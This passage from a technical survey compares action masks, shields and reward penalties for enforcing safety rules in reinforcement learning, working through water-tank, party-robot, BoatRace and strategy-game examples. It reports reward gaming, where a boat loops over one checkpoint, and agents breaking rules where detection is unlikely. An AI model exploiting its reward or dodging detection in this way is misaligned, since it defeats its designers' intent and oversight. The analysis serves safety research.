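A history after which no action is permitted is a dead end, because a policy has to divide a total probability of 1 among the permitted actions and is undefined when there are none. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is available after every history that can occur. Theorem 1 depends on that assumption, but the printed tank formulas do not satisfy it if "open" and "close" are the only actions.

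A separate action called "leave the valve alone" would fill the gap, but it would need a formula of its own. If it were always available, the agent could leave the valve open at 99 litres and the tank could overflow a second later. With only two actions, the designer can instead set different limits for keeping a setting and for changing it:

| Action | If the valve is open now | If the valve is closed now |
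|---|---|---|
| "Open" | The level is at most 97 | The level is at most 93, and the valve was closed one and two seconds ago |
| "Close" | The level is at least 4, and the valve was open one and two seconds ago | The level is at least 2 |

The limit of 97 leaves room for one more second of inflow. After opening at 93, the agent can now choose "open" at 95 and 97, but at 99 it can only choose "close". At least one action is always available, as long as the tank does not start nearly full or nearly empty.

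The BoatRace formulas have a similar gap at the start of the game. Until the boat reaches a checkpoint, "south or east" has never been true, and neither has the corresponding part of the other three formulas, so the formulas block all four moves. The masked boat did sail laps in the experiment, so the software must handle the start in a way the formulas do not show, perhaps by counting one checkpoint as already reached.

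### How a shield finds the limits automatically

A preemptive shield also gives the agent a list of permitted actions, but software works out when each action is permitted. The designer supplies a rule for the whole system and a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction.

The rule is written in safety LTL, a forward-looking logic that has "next" and "always" but not "until" or "eventually". For the tank, the rule requires that the level always stay above 0 and below 100 and that the valve keep each new setting for three steps, but it does not include the number 93.

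The abstraction describes how the water level can change. It must allow for everything the real tank might do, but it can leave out details that do not affect safety, such as the cost of heating. Alshiekh and colleagues can therefore build a shield for an environment they know only roughly.

The software combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. The agent chooses actions, and an opponent playing the environment chooses among the responses that the abstraction allows. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, describe how to solve the game:

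1. Start with the set of all states in which the rule is unbroken.
2. Remove a state if, whatever the agent does there, the environment has a response that takes it outside the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states are called the winning region.
4. For each remaining state, list the actions that keep the agent in the winning region whatever the environment does.

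In a small example, states 0 and 1 are safe and state 2 is not. From state 1, the environment can push the agent into state 2 whatever the agent does, so the software removes state 1 from the states the agent may enter. In state 0, the agent can choose "stay" or "go", and "go" may lead to state 1, so the shield allows only "stay", even though state 1 is itself safe.

The same procedure yields the limit of 93 litres for the tank:

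- If the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98, the valve must stay open for another second and the level may reach 100. The software removes this state.
- If the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96, the valve must stay open and the level may reach 98, which leads to the state just removed. The software removes this state too.
- If the valve is closed and the level is 94, opening it may lead to 96 litres after one second. The agent can keep the valve closed, so this state stays, but the software takes "open" off its list.

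The full game for the tank has 602 states, and the agent can win from most of them. Alshiekh and colleagues compare the need to plan ahead with driving toward a cliff, where the car has to brake long before the edge.

A shield has two properties that a handwritten mask may lack. First, it never leaves the agent without a safe action, because every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the agent there. If the starting state is outside the winning region, the designer learns before training that no shield can enforce the rule. Second, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield removes an action only when necessary, meaning that in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the agent could no longer rule out a violation after taking that action. Both properties depend on the abstraction being correct.

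### What masks and shields cost

| | Pure-past mask | Preemptive shield |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer writes | A condition for each action | A rule for the whole system and a model of the environment |
| What the logic refers to | Present and past | Present and future |
| Who works out the safe limits | The designer | Software |
| Worst-case growth in the agent's task | Exponential in the size of the formulas | Doubly exponential in the size of the rule |
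| Dead ends | The designer must exclude them | Cannot occur if the model is correct |

Most of the computation needed to build a shield goes into translating the rule into an automaton. Solving the resulting game takes time proportional to the game's size, but the game may already be enormous. Varricchione and colleagues present the mask's single-exponential complexity as its main advantage over shields. Their comparison leaves out the designer's work, which for the tank included finding both limits. It also measures complexity against a different formula for each method, and the mask's formula about the past may be much longer than the shield's formula about the future.

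In Theorem 2, Varricchione and colleagues prove that every shield has a pure-past mask that permits exactly the same actions. The proof starts from a finished shield, whose state consists of the abstraction's state and the state of the rule's automaton. It makes the abstraction's state available to the mask as fluents. An older result by Lenore Zuck implies that, for each state of the automaton, a PPLTL formula can describe all the histories leading to it. The mask's condition for each action then lists every combination of abstraction state and automaton state in which the shield permits that action.

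The theorem shows that masks can express whatever shields can, but it does not give designers an easier way to obtain the same protection, because the mask in the proof still needs the model of the environment and they have to build the shield first. In the slides for her 2023 talk, Alechina also acknowledges that the translated formulas can be very large.

Varricchione and colleagues report no results for the tank because, they say, Theorem 2 implies that masked and shielded agents learn the same policies. The implication holds for the mask constructed in the proof but not for the formulas they print. For example, one second after the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, a shield would still allow "open", but the printed formulas would not.

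They recommend a mask when each safety rule corresponds closely to particular actions, when the rule depends on what has already happened, or when no model of the environment is available. They recommend a shield when the rule concerns how the system may develop. By these criteria, a mask suits the party, and a shield suits the tank if its designer has reliable limits on the flow.

The software has to check every action before each choice, so both methods assume that checking a condition takes little computation. Reboul and colleagues mention a civil engineering case where this may not hold. Each action refines a design, and checking whether the result meets the project's constraints may require extensive simulations.

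A mask also needs someone to define its fluents and provide sensors for them. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to extract the facts from raw input such as images. In their Sudoku task, the agent sees a picture of the grid and may write a 1 in a cell only if its row and column have no other 1. The training labels indicate only whether a state breaks the rules, not which number is in each cell. Han and colleagues report far fewer violations than with other methods, but not zero. The mask cannot prevent all violations because it learns partly from the ones the agent commits.

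### Correcting the action after the agent has chosen

A shield can also act after the agent chooses an action. Alshiekh and colleagues call this a post-posed shield. It passes safe actions on unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. If the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, a preemptive shield offers the agent only "close". With a post-posed shield, the agent can still choose "open", but the shield sends "close" to the valve.

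The replacement raises the question of what the agent should learn from the step. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest two answers:

- The agent can receive a penalty for the action it chose. It then learns to avoid the action without ever having carried it out.
- The agent can credit the chosen action with the reward that the replacement earned. It may then go on choosing "open" at 95 litres, because the result is always that of "close".

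Neither answer guarantees that the final policy is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The agent can rank its actions so that the shield stays closer to the agent's choice by carrying out the highest-ranked safe action.

A post-posed shield works with an agent that is already trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield. A preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a different list of actions at each step. Alechina and Logan note that post-posed shields can be easier to combine with some algorithms that use neural networks.

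The agent may perform worse, however, if it trains without the shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents trained with a preemptive shield to agents given a post-posed shield only after training, on tasks that included a bouncing ball, a car's cruise control and an oil pump. The agents with the preemptive shield did better because they had learned a nearly optimal strategy within its limits, while the others had sometimes learned an unsafe strategy that the shield then had to override. Since only one group trained with a shield, the result shows the benefit of learning under the restrictions, but it may be little evidence about a post-posed shield that is active from the start.

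### Why a mask can enforce "never" but not "eventually"

Masks and shields enforce prohibitions. Alechina and Logan define a safety rule as one where every history that breaks the rule has a step after which nothing can repair the violation. The robot breaks the rule "Guest 3 never receives beer" when it serves that guest beer, so a mask can enforce the rule by removing the "serve" action just before that step.

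No single action can break the rule "Guest 3 eventually receives a drink", because however long the guest has waited, the robot could still bring the drink later. The mask therefore has no action to remove.

A mask can force an action by removing all the others. At 99 litres, the corrected tank mask leaves only "close". This works because the designer can identify the moment when every alternative is forbidden. A deadline can create such a moment for the party robot too. If guest 3 must have a drink within 100 steps, a mask could remove any action that would make the robot late. To specify those actions, the designer would need to know how long the robot takes to fetch a drink and what might delay it. That requires a model of the environment, which a shield also needs.

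Without a deadline, only the reward can get the robot to serve each guest a first drink. Suppose the child is the only guest still without one, and the robot picks up a beer. If it cannot put the beer down, it cannot serve anyone or fetch a coke. It can still move around, so this is not a dead end, and it breaks no prohibition by wandering until the party ends. The best policy under Theorem 1 picks up a coke instead, but only because deliveries are rewarded.

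## When a penalty stops unsafe actions and when it does not

Suppose an agent can earn an extra reward G by breaking a rule, compared with the best it could do while keeping it. A penalty P follows k steps later if the sensors detect the violation, which they do with probability d. Discounting reduces a penalty k steps away to γ^k · P, so an agent that maximises its expected reward keeps the rule only if

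d · γ^k · P > G

If an unsafe action gains the agent 10, has a 0.5 probability of being detected and is penalised 20 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the penalty to 0.99 to the power 20, or about 0.818, of its size. The agent therefore expects to lose 0.5 × 0.818, or about 0.409, for each unit of penalty. To deter the action, the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ 0.409, or about 24.5.

### What moves the threshold

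The table keeps the gain at 10 and the discount factor at 0.99.

| Chance of detection | Delay in steps | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 149 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 245 |

If the episode ends before the penalty arrives, or if the sensors can never detect the violation, no penalty is large enough.

A single penalty usually has to cover many situations, and the gain differs between them. When the party robot stood beside a child with a beer and the nearest adult was ten moves away, it gained only about 0.01 by serving the child, so a penalty of 0.5 was ample. Suppose instead that every adult already has a drink and the robot cannot put the beer down. Keeping the rule now earns it nothing, the gain rises to 1, and the robot serves the child despite the same penalty. (Serving the child also frees its gripper for later deliveries,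 which raises the gain further.)

The chance of detection also varies from place to place. With a penalty of 50 and a delay of 20 steps, the expected loss from a violation is about 20 where a camera detects half of all violations, but only about 2 where it detects one in twenty. If each violation gains the agent 10, the best policy is to break the rule only where detection is unlikely.

A designer might respond by setting the penalty very high. This has a cost if the sensors sometimes report a violation that did not happen. If they do so with probability f whenever the agent keeps the rule, the condition becomes

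(d − f) · γ^k · P > G

With f = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the penalty must exceed about 30.6. At that size, false alarms reduce the agent's reward for each lawful action by about 2.5 on average. If the lawful action earns less than that, the agent does better to stand still.

### Violations caused by exploration

The threshold applies to an agent that has finished learning. Before then, random exploration causes violations too. With an exploration rate of 0.2 and five actions, one of them unsafe, the chance is

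0.2 × 1/5 = 0.04

or 4% on each visit to a state where the unsafe action is available. The size of the penalty does not appear in this calculation. After 17 visits the agent has about an even chance of having committed at least one violation, and after 100 visits the chance is 98%. A mask reduces it to zero.

A penalty can still affect how often the agent visits such states. The party robots learned with Sarsa, whose value estimates include the effects of the agent's own random choices. With a penalty of 25, a 4% risk of incurring it lowers the reward by an average of 1 per visit, so a Sarsa agent may learn to carry its beer around the child instead of passing close by. Q-learning estimates values as if the agent will always choose the best action from then on, so a Q-learning agent has no such reason to keep its distance.

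Designers often lower the exploration rate during training, so the risk of a violation is highest at the start, when the agent has learned least. In the BoatRace experiment, Varricchione and colleagues started the rate at 1 and reduced it to 0.01 over 100,000 steps. With five actions, that would reduce the chance of a violation per visit from 20% to 0.2%.

Some algorithms, such as policy gradient methods, have no exploration rate. They give each action a score, convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and draw an action according to those probabilities. A penalty lowers the unsafe action's score and therefore its probability. That probability has no fixed minimum, but it stays above zero as long as the score is finite.

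### Paying for compliance or charging for violations

The original restraining bolt adds reward for compliance, while later versions, called normative restraining bolts, subtract reward for violations. The two schemes are nearly interchangeable when each episode receives a single verdict. Suppose a designer either adds 5 when the whole episode complies or subtracts 5 when it does not. A policy that complies with probability p receives 5p on average under the first scheme and 5p − 5 under the second. The difference is 5 for every policy, so both schemes rank the policies in the same order.

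Discounting complicates this if episodes differ in length. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 5 at the end of the episode is worth about 4.1 after 200 steps and 1.8 after 1,000. This gives the agent an incentive to finish early if it expects a reward and to delay if it expects a penalty. The equivalence is exact only without discounting or when the verdict always comes at the same step.

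A verdict at every step can reverse the order altogether. Suppose each delivery earns 1 and the party ends after the fourth delivery or after 1,000 steps. The bolt either adds 0.1 for each step that complies or subtracts 0.1 for each step that does not. Without discounting, three robots would receive these totals:

| Robot's behaviour | Steps | Steps in violation | Total with reward for compliance | Total with penalty for violation |
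|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes four lawful deliveries | 40 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Makes three lawful deliveries, then wanders | 1,000 | 0 | 103 | 3 |
| Makes three lawful deliveries, breaks the rule at ten steps, then wanders | 1,000 | 10 | 102 | 2 |

The penalty ranks the robot that finishes its work highest. The reward for compliance ranks that robot lowest, below one that broke the rule ten times, because it rewards every additional step. The two totals always differ by 0.1 times the number of steps, so both schemes rank the robots the same way if every episode has the same length.

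Penalising the robot at every step can also distort its behaviour. If the verdict stays at "broken" after a violation, the robot receives a penalty of 0.1 per step for the rest of the evening. It can reduce the total penalty by ending the party sooner, for instance by rushing through the remaining deliveries whether they are lawful or not.

### Whether an infinite penalty equals a mask

Zhang and colleagues argue that an infinite penalty would turn their chess method into a hard mask. This is correct for the optimal policy, though a large enough finite penalty would also work. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.999, an agent's total discounted reward can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.999), or 1,000. An immediate and certain penalty above 1,000 therefore outweighs any possible gain. The chess method needs a much smaller penalty, because a forbidden move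 ends the attempt and the agent earns nothing afterwards.

Even for the optimal policy, an infinite penalty prevents unsafe actions only if the agent can always avoid the penalty. If a car has some risk of collision however it drives, an infinite penalty for collisions gives every policy an expected reward of minus infinity. A policy with a 1% risk of collision then ranks no higher than one with a 50% risk.

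The claim fails while the agent is still learning the optimal policy. An agent learns about a penalty by incurring it, whereas a masked agent never has to try the action. If exploration gives the agent a 4% chance of a violation each time it visits a state, an infinite penalty makes its expected loss infinite, however well it behaves the rest of the time. Every policy it can follow during training that ever visits such a state therefore looks equally bad, and it has no basis for improving. A softmax policy has the same problem because it always gives the forbidden action some probability.

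Training software may also prevent a very large penalty from having its full effect. The code that Huang and Ontañón used for their strategy-game experiments divides each reward by the running variance of the agent's returns, then limits the result to a range, usually −10 to 10. With that range, a penalty of one million would be reduced to 10 or less. It would also increase the variance, which would shrink the ordinary rewards the agent is supposed to learn from.

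### What researchers have compared

Six sets of experiments are relevant to the choice between penalties and masks. They include those by Varricchione, Huang, Krasowski and their respective colleagues, and two more recent studies. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) tested masks for continuous controls such as thrust. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong without a mask.

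| Experiment | What the mask removes | What the masked agent was compared with | Penalty for forbidden actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocktail party, Varricchione and colleagues | Unsafe servings and some useless ones | A bolt that rewards compliance | No |
| BoatRace, Varricchione and colleagues | Moves in the wrong direction | An agent without a mask | No |
| Strategy game, Huang and Ontañón | Invalid choices of unit | Penalties of four sizes, including zero | Yes |
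| Pendulum and drone, Krasowski and colleagues | Unsafe control commands | Replacement, projection and no safeguard | Only in addition to a safeguard |
| Four control tasks, Stolz and colleagues | Unsafe commands in three tasks, a power limit in one | Replacement and no mask | No |
| Craftax and MiniHack, Zabounidis and colleagues | Mostly invalid actions | An agent without a mask | No |

None of these experiments compares a mask with a plain penalty for unsafe actions. The only direct test of penalties, in the strategy game, concerns efficiency. All the work except that of Zabounidis and colleagues predates 2025. These older results help explain how the methods work, but they are poor estimates of how today's agents would perform.

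### Counting violations at the cocktail party

The party experiment is the only one here that compares a mask with a restraining bolt. Varricchione and colleagues limited each episode to 1,000 steps and averaged each robot's reward over blocks of 100 episodes. The masked robot had a higher median reward and learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner. The robot with the bolt committed a median of 164.5 violations in an experiment with ten runs of 4,000 episodes each.

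Varricchione and colleagues do not state whether 164.5 is the number of violations per run, per block or per episode, but it is most likely the total per run. They took their set-up from the 2019 party experiment, in which an episode ended as soon as the robot could no longer satisfy the rule. If they kept that feature, an episode contains at most one violation and a block at most 100, so 164.5 must be the count for a whole run. The robot would then have broken the rule in about one episode in 24.

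Exploration alone could explain that many violations. If the robot has six actions, exploration would make it take a particular unsafe one about once in 30 opportunities. About 4,900 opportunities, or 1.2 per episode, would then produce 164.5 violations even if the robot never broke the rule except while exploring. The count is good evidence that a bolt does not prevent violations during training, but weak evidence about whether its reward was large enough. Varricchione and colleagues report results for only one bolt and give no separate count with exploration switched off.

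Varricchione and colleagues say the masked robot learned faster because it had fewer actions to choose from. This is an advantage in efficiency, since some of the actions the mask removes are useless but not unsafe.

### Reward gaming in BoatRace

In reward gaming, an agent scores well by exploiting a loophole in its reward instead of doing what the designer wanted. The unmasked boat in BoatRace did this by going back and forth over one checkpoint. Leike and colleagues, who published the game in 2017, had already trained two deep-learning agents on it, and neither learned to sail laps as well as possible.

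Krasowski and colleagues list this kind of loophole among the risks of putting a safety rule in the reward. A designer who writes the reward by hand may overlook a detail, and the agent may learn unsafe behaviour as a result. They add that even a correct reward does not guarantee a safe policy, because trained agents cope badly with situations unlike those in training. An agent may also learn to act safely but ignore the task.

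Varricchione and colleagues corrected the boat's behaviour with a mask. They did not try a penalty for sailing the wrong way, which might have been enough. On a track of eight squares, a full lap earns 12 from the checkpoints and loses 8 for the steps, a net reward of 4 in eight steps. Going back and forth earns a net reward of 1 every two steps, which is the same rate. Any penalty for an anticlockwise move, however small, would therefore make laps the better choice.

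The mask also determines most of the boat's route. After each checkpoint, it allows only two of the four directions. On a ring-shaped track, one of them usually takes the boat onwards and the other runs it into an obstacle, so the boat has little left to learn except to avoid obstacles. The experiment shows that a designer who already knows the right route can enforce it with a mask. It does not test safety, although Varricchione and colleagues point out that a boat moving back and forth could endanger others on the same water.

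### Penalties and masks in the strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested penalties on maps of four sizes. At each step the agent picked a square, then an order for the unit on it. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a random choice of square was valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about once in 300 on the largest.

The agents trained for 500,000 steps, either with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per invalid choice or with a mask. The table gives the average score from four runs. A score of 40 means that the agent harvested and returned all the nearby resources.

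| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 17.37 |

The size of the penalty mattered most on the smallest map, where the agent earned nothing with a penalty of 1. A harvest earns only 1, so a single penalty cancels it out. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the large penalty discouraged the agent from exploring. On the three larger maps, no penalty worked. The masked agents found their first reward within about 0.08% of training, or 400 steps, while the penalised agents on those maps needed between 0.4% and 3.4%.

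Even the harshest penalty did not reliably stop the invalid choices. On the largest map, agents with a penalty of 1 still chose an empty square about 50 times per episode on average. One of the four runs could account for that average alone if it chose an empty square at nearly every one of its 200 steps.

This game is an unusually difficult setting for a penalty, because nearly every random choice on a large map is forbidden. At the party only one or two actions are forbidden at a time, so a penalty would interfere much less with the search for reward. The mask covered the choice of unit and target, but the agent could still give a valid unit an order that the unit could not carry out.

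Huang and Ontañón also tested naive masking, in which the mask limits the agent's choices but is not part of the learning update. These agents scored 59.61 on the smallest map, where they learned to cross to the other side for more resources. On the largest map, they took 49% of training to reach a score of 40, compared with 18% for ordinary masking, and their policies changed much more abruptly between updates. A mask can therefore enforce a rule perfectly and still slow learning if the update does not include it.

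### Masking, replacement and projection

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the forbidden actions are unsafe. One agent balances a pendulum and another keeps a simulated drone hovering at a fixed point. Krasowski and colleagues first computed a region that the agent can always stay inside, like a shield's winning region, even when disturbances within known limits push the drone about. They then used the same region for a mask and for two safeguards that, like a post-posed shield, correct the action after the agent has chosen it:

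- Replacement exchanges an unsafe action for a random safe one, or for the action of a backup controller.
- Projection exchanges an unsafe action for the nearest safe one.

Masking is harder here than at the party because thrust varies continuously, so it is impossible to check every value in turn. Krasowski and colleagues instead scale the whole range down to fit the safe one. If commands run from −1 to 1 and only those from −0.2 to 0.2 are safe, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.1. The method requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. With several controls, the allowed commands must also form a box, which can exclude many safe combinations.

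They trained every combination of safeguard and learning algorithm ten times. None of the three safeguards allowed a violation. The table gives the drone's results after training, for three of the five algorithms. TD3 and the first version of PPO choose from a continuous range of commands, and the second version of PPO chooses from a fixed list. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Violation rate without a safeguard | Reward without a safeguard | Masking | Replacement by a random safe action | Projection |
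|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, fixed list | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |

Replacement performed best on average over the five algorithms, but the ranking varied by algorithm, and masking did best with TD3. The differences between safeguards are mostly small compared with the difference between having one and having none. The exception is PPO with a fixed list, which learned to hover without violations even with no safeguard, probably because the reward for staying near the target also rewards staying safe. In a task where the unsafe action earns more reward, the ordinary reward would not teach the agent to avoid it.

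The unprotected agents received no penalty for leaving the safe region, so the results don't show how well a penalty alone would have worked. Krasowski and colleagues did test adding a penalty to replacement and projection, applied each time the safeguard had to correct the agent's action. On average, this gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections. With projection and the fixed-list version of PPO, for example, the share of corrected actions fell from 46% to 2%, and the reward improved from −0.34 to −0.24. However, TD3 with replacement did slightly worse when the penalty was added.

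Unlike a restraining bolt, a penalty used in this way only has to reduce how often the agent proposes unsafe actions, because the safeguard already stops all of them. A badly chosen penalty size may hurt the agent's performance, but it cannot cause a violation.

Projection was the hardest of the three methods to use. Small numerical errors could leave the software unable to find any safe action. Projection also tends to choose actions at the edge of what is safe, which leaves the agent fewer safe options at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues recommend masking when the agent chooses from a list of actions, but they caution that two stabilisation tasks are too few to show which method is best.

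Stolz and colleagues removed the restriction to boxes. One of their three masks scales each command along a line from the centre of the safe set, so a command 60% of the way to the edge of the full range becomes one 60% of the way to the edge of the safe set, in the same direction. They report that all three masks led to higher final rewards and faster learning than no mask on four control tasks. In three of these tasks, the masks removed commands that could cause a collision or take a drone out of its safe region. This suggests that the restriction to boxes, rather than masking itself, may have held back the masked agents in the earlier benchmark.

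### How discouraging an action in one place suppresses it elsewhere

Zabounidis and colleagues propose that agents learn slowly without a mask because of what they call valid action suppression. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so when training lowers an action's score in states where the action is useless, it also tends to lower the score in states the agent has not reached yet, where the action may be essential.

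A small example from Huang and Ontañón shows where the pressure comes from. An agent has four actions with equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. It takes the first and receives a reward of 1. The update pushes the four scores in these directions:

- Without a mask: +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25
- With the third action masked: +0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33

Without a mask, every success with another action lowers the score of the third. With the mask, that score stays where it is.

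Suppose a corridor ends in a staircase, and the action "descend" works only on the staircase. The agent spends its early training in the corridor, where moving right is the useful action. Each update there makes "descend" less likely, so by the time the agent reaches the stairs, it rarely tries the action it needs.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove a limit on how likely such an action can remain. With n actions that start out equally likely, its probability at the unvisited state after T updates is at most

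e^(−K) / n

where K is the total of the downward pushes from the states visited so far. The proof requires that the action is always worse than some valid alternative in those states, and that the network represents the visited and unvisited states in a similar way. It also assumes that this representation stays fixed during training, which is not true of a real network.

The prediction was tested in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. The probability of "Descend" started at about 0.023 and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, even when the agent was standing on a staircase. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability at staircases was between about 0.5 and 1.

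Designers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices varied, to prevent this sort of collapse. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that such a bonus guarantees a minimum probability, but that minimum can be extremely small. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, it is e to the power −10,000.

The unmasked agents eventually recovered. In Craftax, the best unmasked agent finished with 43.9, against 45.6 for the same kind of agent with a mask. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent finished slightly ahead, 19.2 to 18.9. The difference in speed was clearer, with masked agents reaching a score of 1.0 after 63% of training and unmasked agents after 84%. These results, each from four runs, concern efficiency, although Zabounidis and colleagues also count catastrophic actions, such as walking into lava, as invalid.

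Safety penalties could cause suppression too. If a robot that uses a neural network receives a large penalty for serving beer to children, it may become reluctant to serve beer to adults it has not met. In the theorem, the downward push grows with how much worse the action is than the agent's average choice, so a larger penalty would make the effect stronger. Zabounidis and colleagues did not vary the size of a penalty, so this prediction still needs testing. If it is correct, a designer who raises the penalty to deter every violation may also deter some behaviour the rule allows.

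### Taking the mask away

In the strategy game, agents that lost their mask after training kept between 43% and 84% of their score, depending on the map. Huang and Ontañón considered this encouraging, because on the larger maps these agents still did far better than those trained with penalties.

Zabounidis and colleagues found a much steeper drop. In Craftax, agents that had scored between 30 and 46 with a mask fell to −0.9 without it. In a short MiniHack corridor, where the agent has to open doors, scores fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. Agents that had trained without a mask were unaffected, since they had no mask to remove.

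Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's internal representation. With a mask in place, the network never has to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it is not, and its representations of the two remained very similar. The result may have been milder in the strategy game because a wrong choice of unit there wasted a step, whereas some of the actions masked in Craftax could be catastrophic.

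Their remedy is to train the network, while the true mask is still in place, to predict which actions are valid. After training, the predictions replace the true mask. The best version scored 43.2 in Craftax using its own predictions, close to the 43.9 scored by the agent trained without a mask. The predictions were about 99% accurate.

That accuracy is enough to play a game well, but not to enforce a safety rule. At an error rate of 1%, a predictor misjudges about ten in every 1,000 actions, and each error may block a safe action or permit an unsafe one. The training method also gives the most weight to errors that would most change the agent's behaviour, whether or not they would cause harm. An agent that relies on its own predictions therefore loses the guarantee it had with the true mask.

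## What a mask's guarantee depends on

A masked agent never takes an action that its mask forbids. To conclude that no child at the party will get alcohol from the robot, a designer needs six premises:

1. The mask's sensors report the facts correctly.
2. The rule, as written, covers the harm.
3. At least one permitted action always exists.
4. Actions have the effects that the designer assumed.
5. The agent cannot cause the harm through a permitted action, or through a channel that the mask does not check.
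6. The mask stays in place after training.

No violation occurs if all six premises hold, but if one fails, a child may get a beer even though the software has no bugs. Varricchione and colleagues state two of the premises as conditions of their method, namely that the mask can perceive the relevant fluents and that some action is always available. Their proof does not cover the others, which concern how the formulas relate to the world.

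### Misreading a guest's age

Suppose the age estimator mistakes 2% of minors for adults, and over many parties the robot is about to serve alcohol to a minor 500 times. The mask will let about 10 of these servings through (500 × 0.02). If the errors are independent, the chance that it lets none through is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000.

A robot rewarded for deliveries will tend to run into such errors. If the mask blocks "serve" at one seat, the robot carries the beer on until it reaches a guest the mask allows it to serve. That guest may be an adult, or a minor whose age the estimator got wrong.

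The designer can make the estimator more cautious, for instance by treating everyone who looks younger than 25 as a minor. The mask then misses fewer minors but refuses more adults.

A mask can permit an unsafe action if the software records a missing reading as false. The party formula permits alcohol if the guest is "not a minor". If the camera fails and the software records "minor" as false, the formula permits serving beer even to a minor. The designer can avoid this by requiring a positive reading that the guest is an adult, so that the mask blocks alcohol when the camera fails.

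With a history-dependent rule, a single misreading can have lasting effects. If the sensor misses guest 3's first drink, the mask's memory stays wrong and the robot may serve that guest a second drink at any time that evening.

Han and colleagues measured how often a mask fails when a neural network supplies its facts. Across 16 puzzle tasks, the masked agent committed violations in 0.1% to 6.1% of training episodes. PPO, a standard algorithm, did so in 14.9% to 100% of episodes without a mask. The masked agent's violations were most frequent early in training, before the network had learned to read the puzzles.

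This mask treats the most likely reading of the picture as certain, so it is no more cautious when the picture is unclear. The method excludes impossible readings, such as two different numbers in one cell, but the reading it picks can still be wrong.

### When the rule leaves out part of the harm

Even if every sensor reading is correct and the robot keeps the rule "do not serve alcohol to minors", a child can still get a beer if the robot serves it to an adult who passes it on.

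Widening the rule to forbid alcohol at any table with a minor would deny drinks to parents who would never share them, and an adult from another table could still bring the minor a drink. No proof can establish that a rule covers the whole harm, because a proof can only refer to the harm as someone has written it down.

A camera that detects a child drinking beer is too late to block the serving, but it can trigger a penalty in the robot's reward. If the robot's state distinguishes the tables, the robot can learn which tables not to serve beer to, even though nobody has written a condition for them.

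### When no permitted action remains

When a mask blocks an action, the software usually rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives "serve" a probability of 0.5, "move" 0.3 and "pick up" 0.2. If the mask blocks "serve", the software divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, so "move" gets 0.6 and "pick up" gets 0.4. If the mask blocks all three, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero.

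Some masking code avoids the division by giving every forbidden action the same very low score. This works as long as at least one permitted action has a normal score. If every action is forbidden, all the scores are equal, and the softmax function makes the actions equally likely. The agent then takes a forbidden action at random, and the software may not report an error.

The water tank example showed that a designer can create such a dead end by accident, even with correct limits. A shield prevents dead ends by permitting only actions that leave a safe way to continue. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) applies the same test to continuous commands.

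Both need a model of what might happen next. Without one, the designer can name a fallback action for the software to use when the list of allowed actions is empty. Standing still may be a harmless fallback for a robot waiter, but a drone in the air has no equivalent. Some masks instead fall back on the least bad action, so they sometimes permit a violation.

### Worn valves, late commands and gusts of wind

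The limit of 93 litres for opening the tank's valve assumes that at most 2 litres flow in each second and that the valve closes as soon as the agent tells it to. In general, if up to r litres flow in each second and the valve takes d extra seconds to close, the highest safe level for opening it is

99 − r · (3 + d)

because the valve must stay open for three seconds and the level may not go above 99.

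| Fastest inflow, litres per second | Extra seconds to close | Highest safe level for opening, litres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 93 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 91 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 89 |

If the valve wears out and lets in 2.5 litres per second, a mask with the old limit can let the tank overflow. The agent may open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank holds 100.5. The designer can calculate the limit for the worst valve that might be in use, but then less of the tank can be used. A flow meter adds protection, because the system can raise an alarm when the inflow exceeds the assumed maximum.

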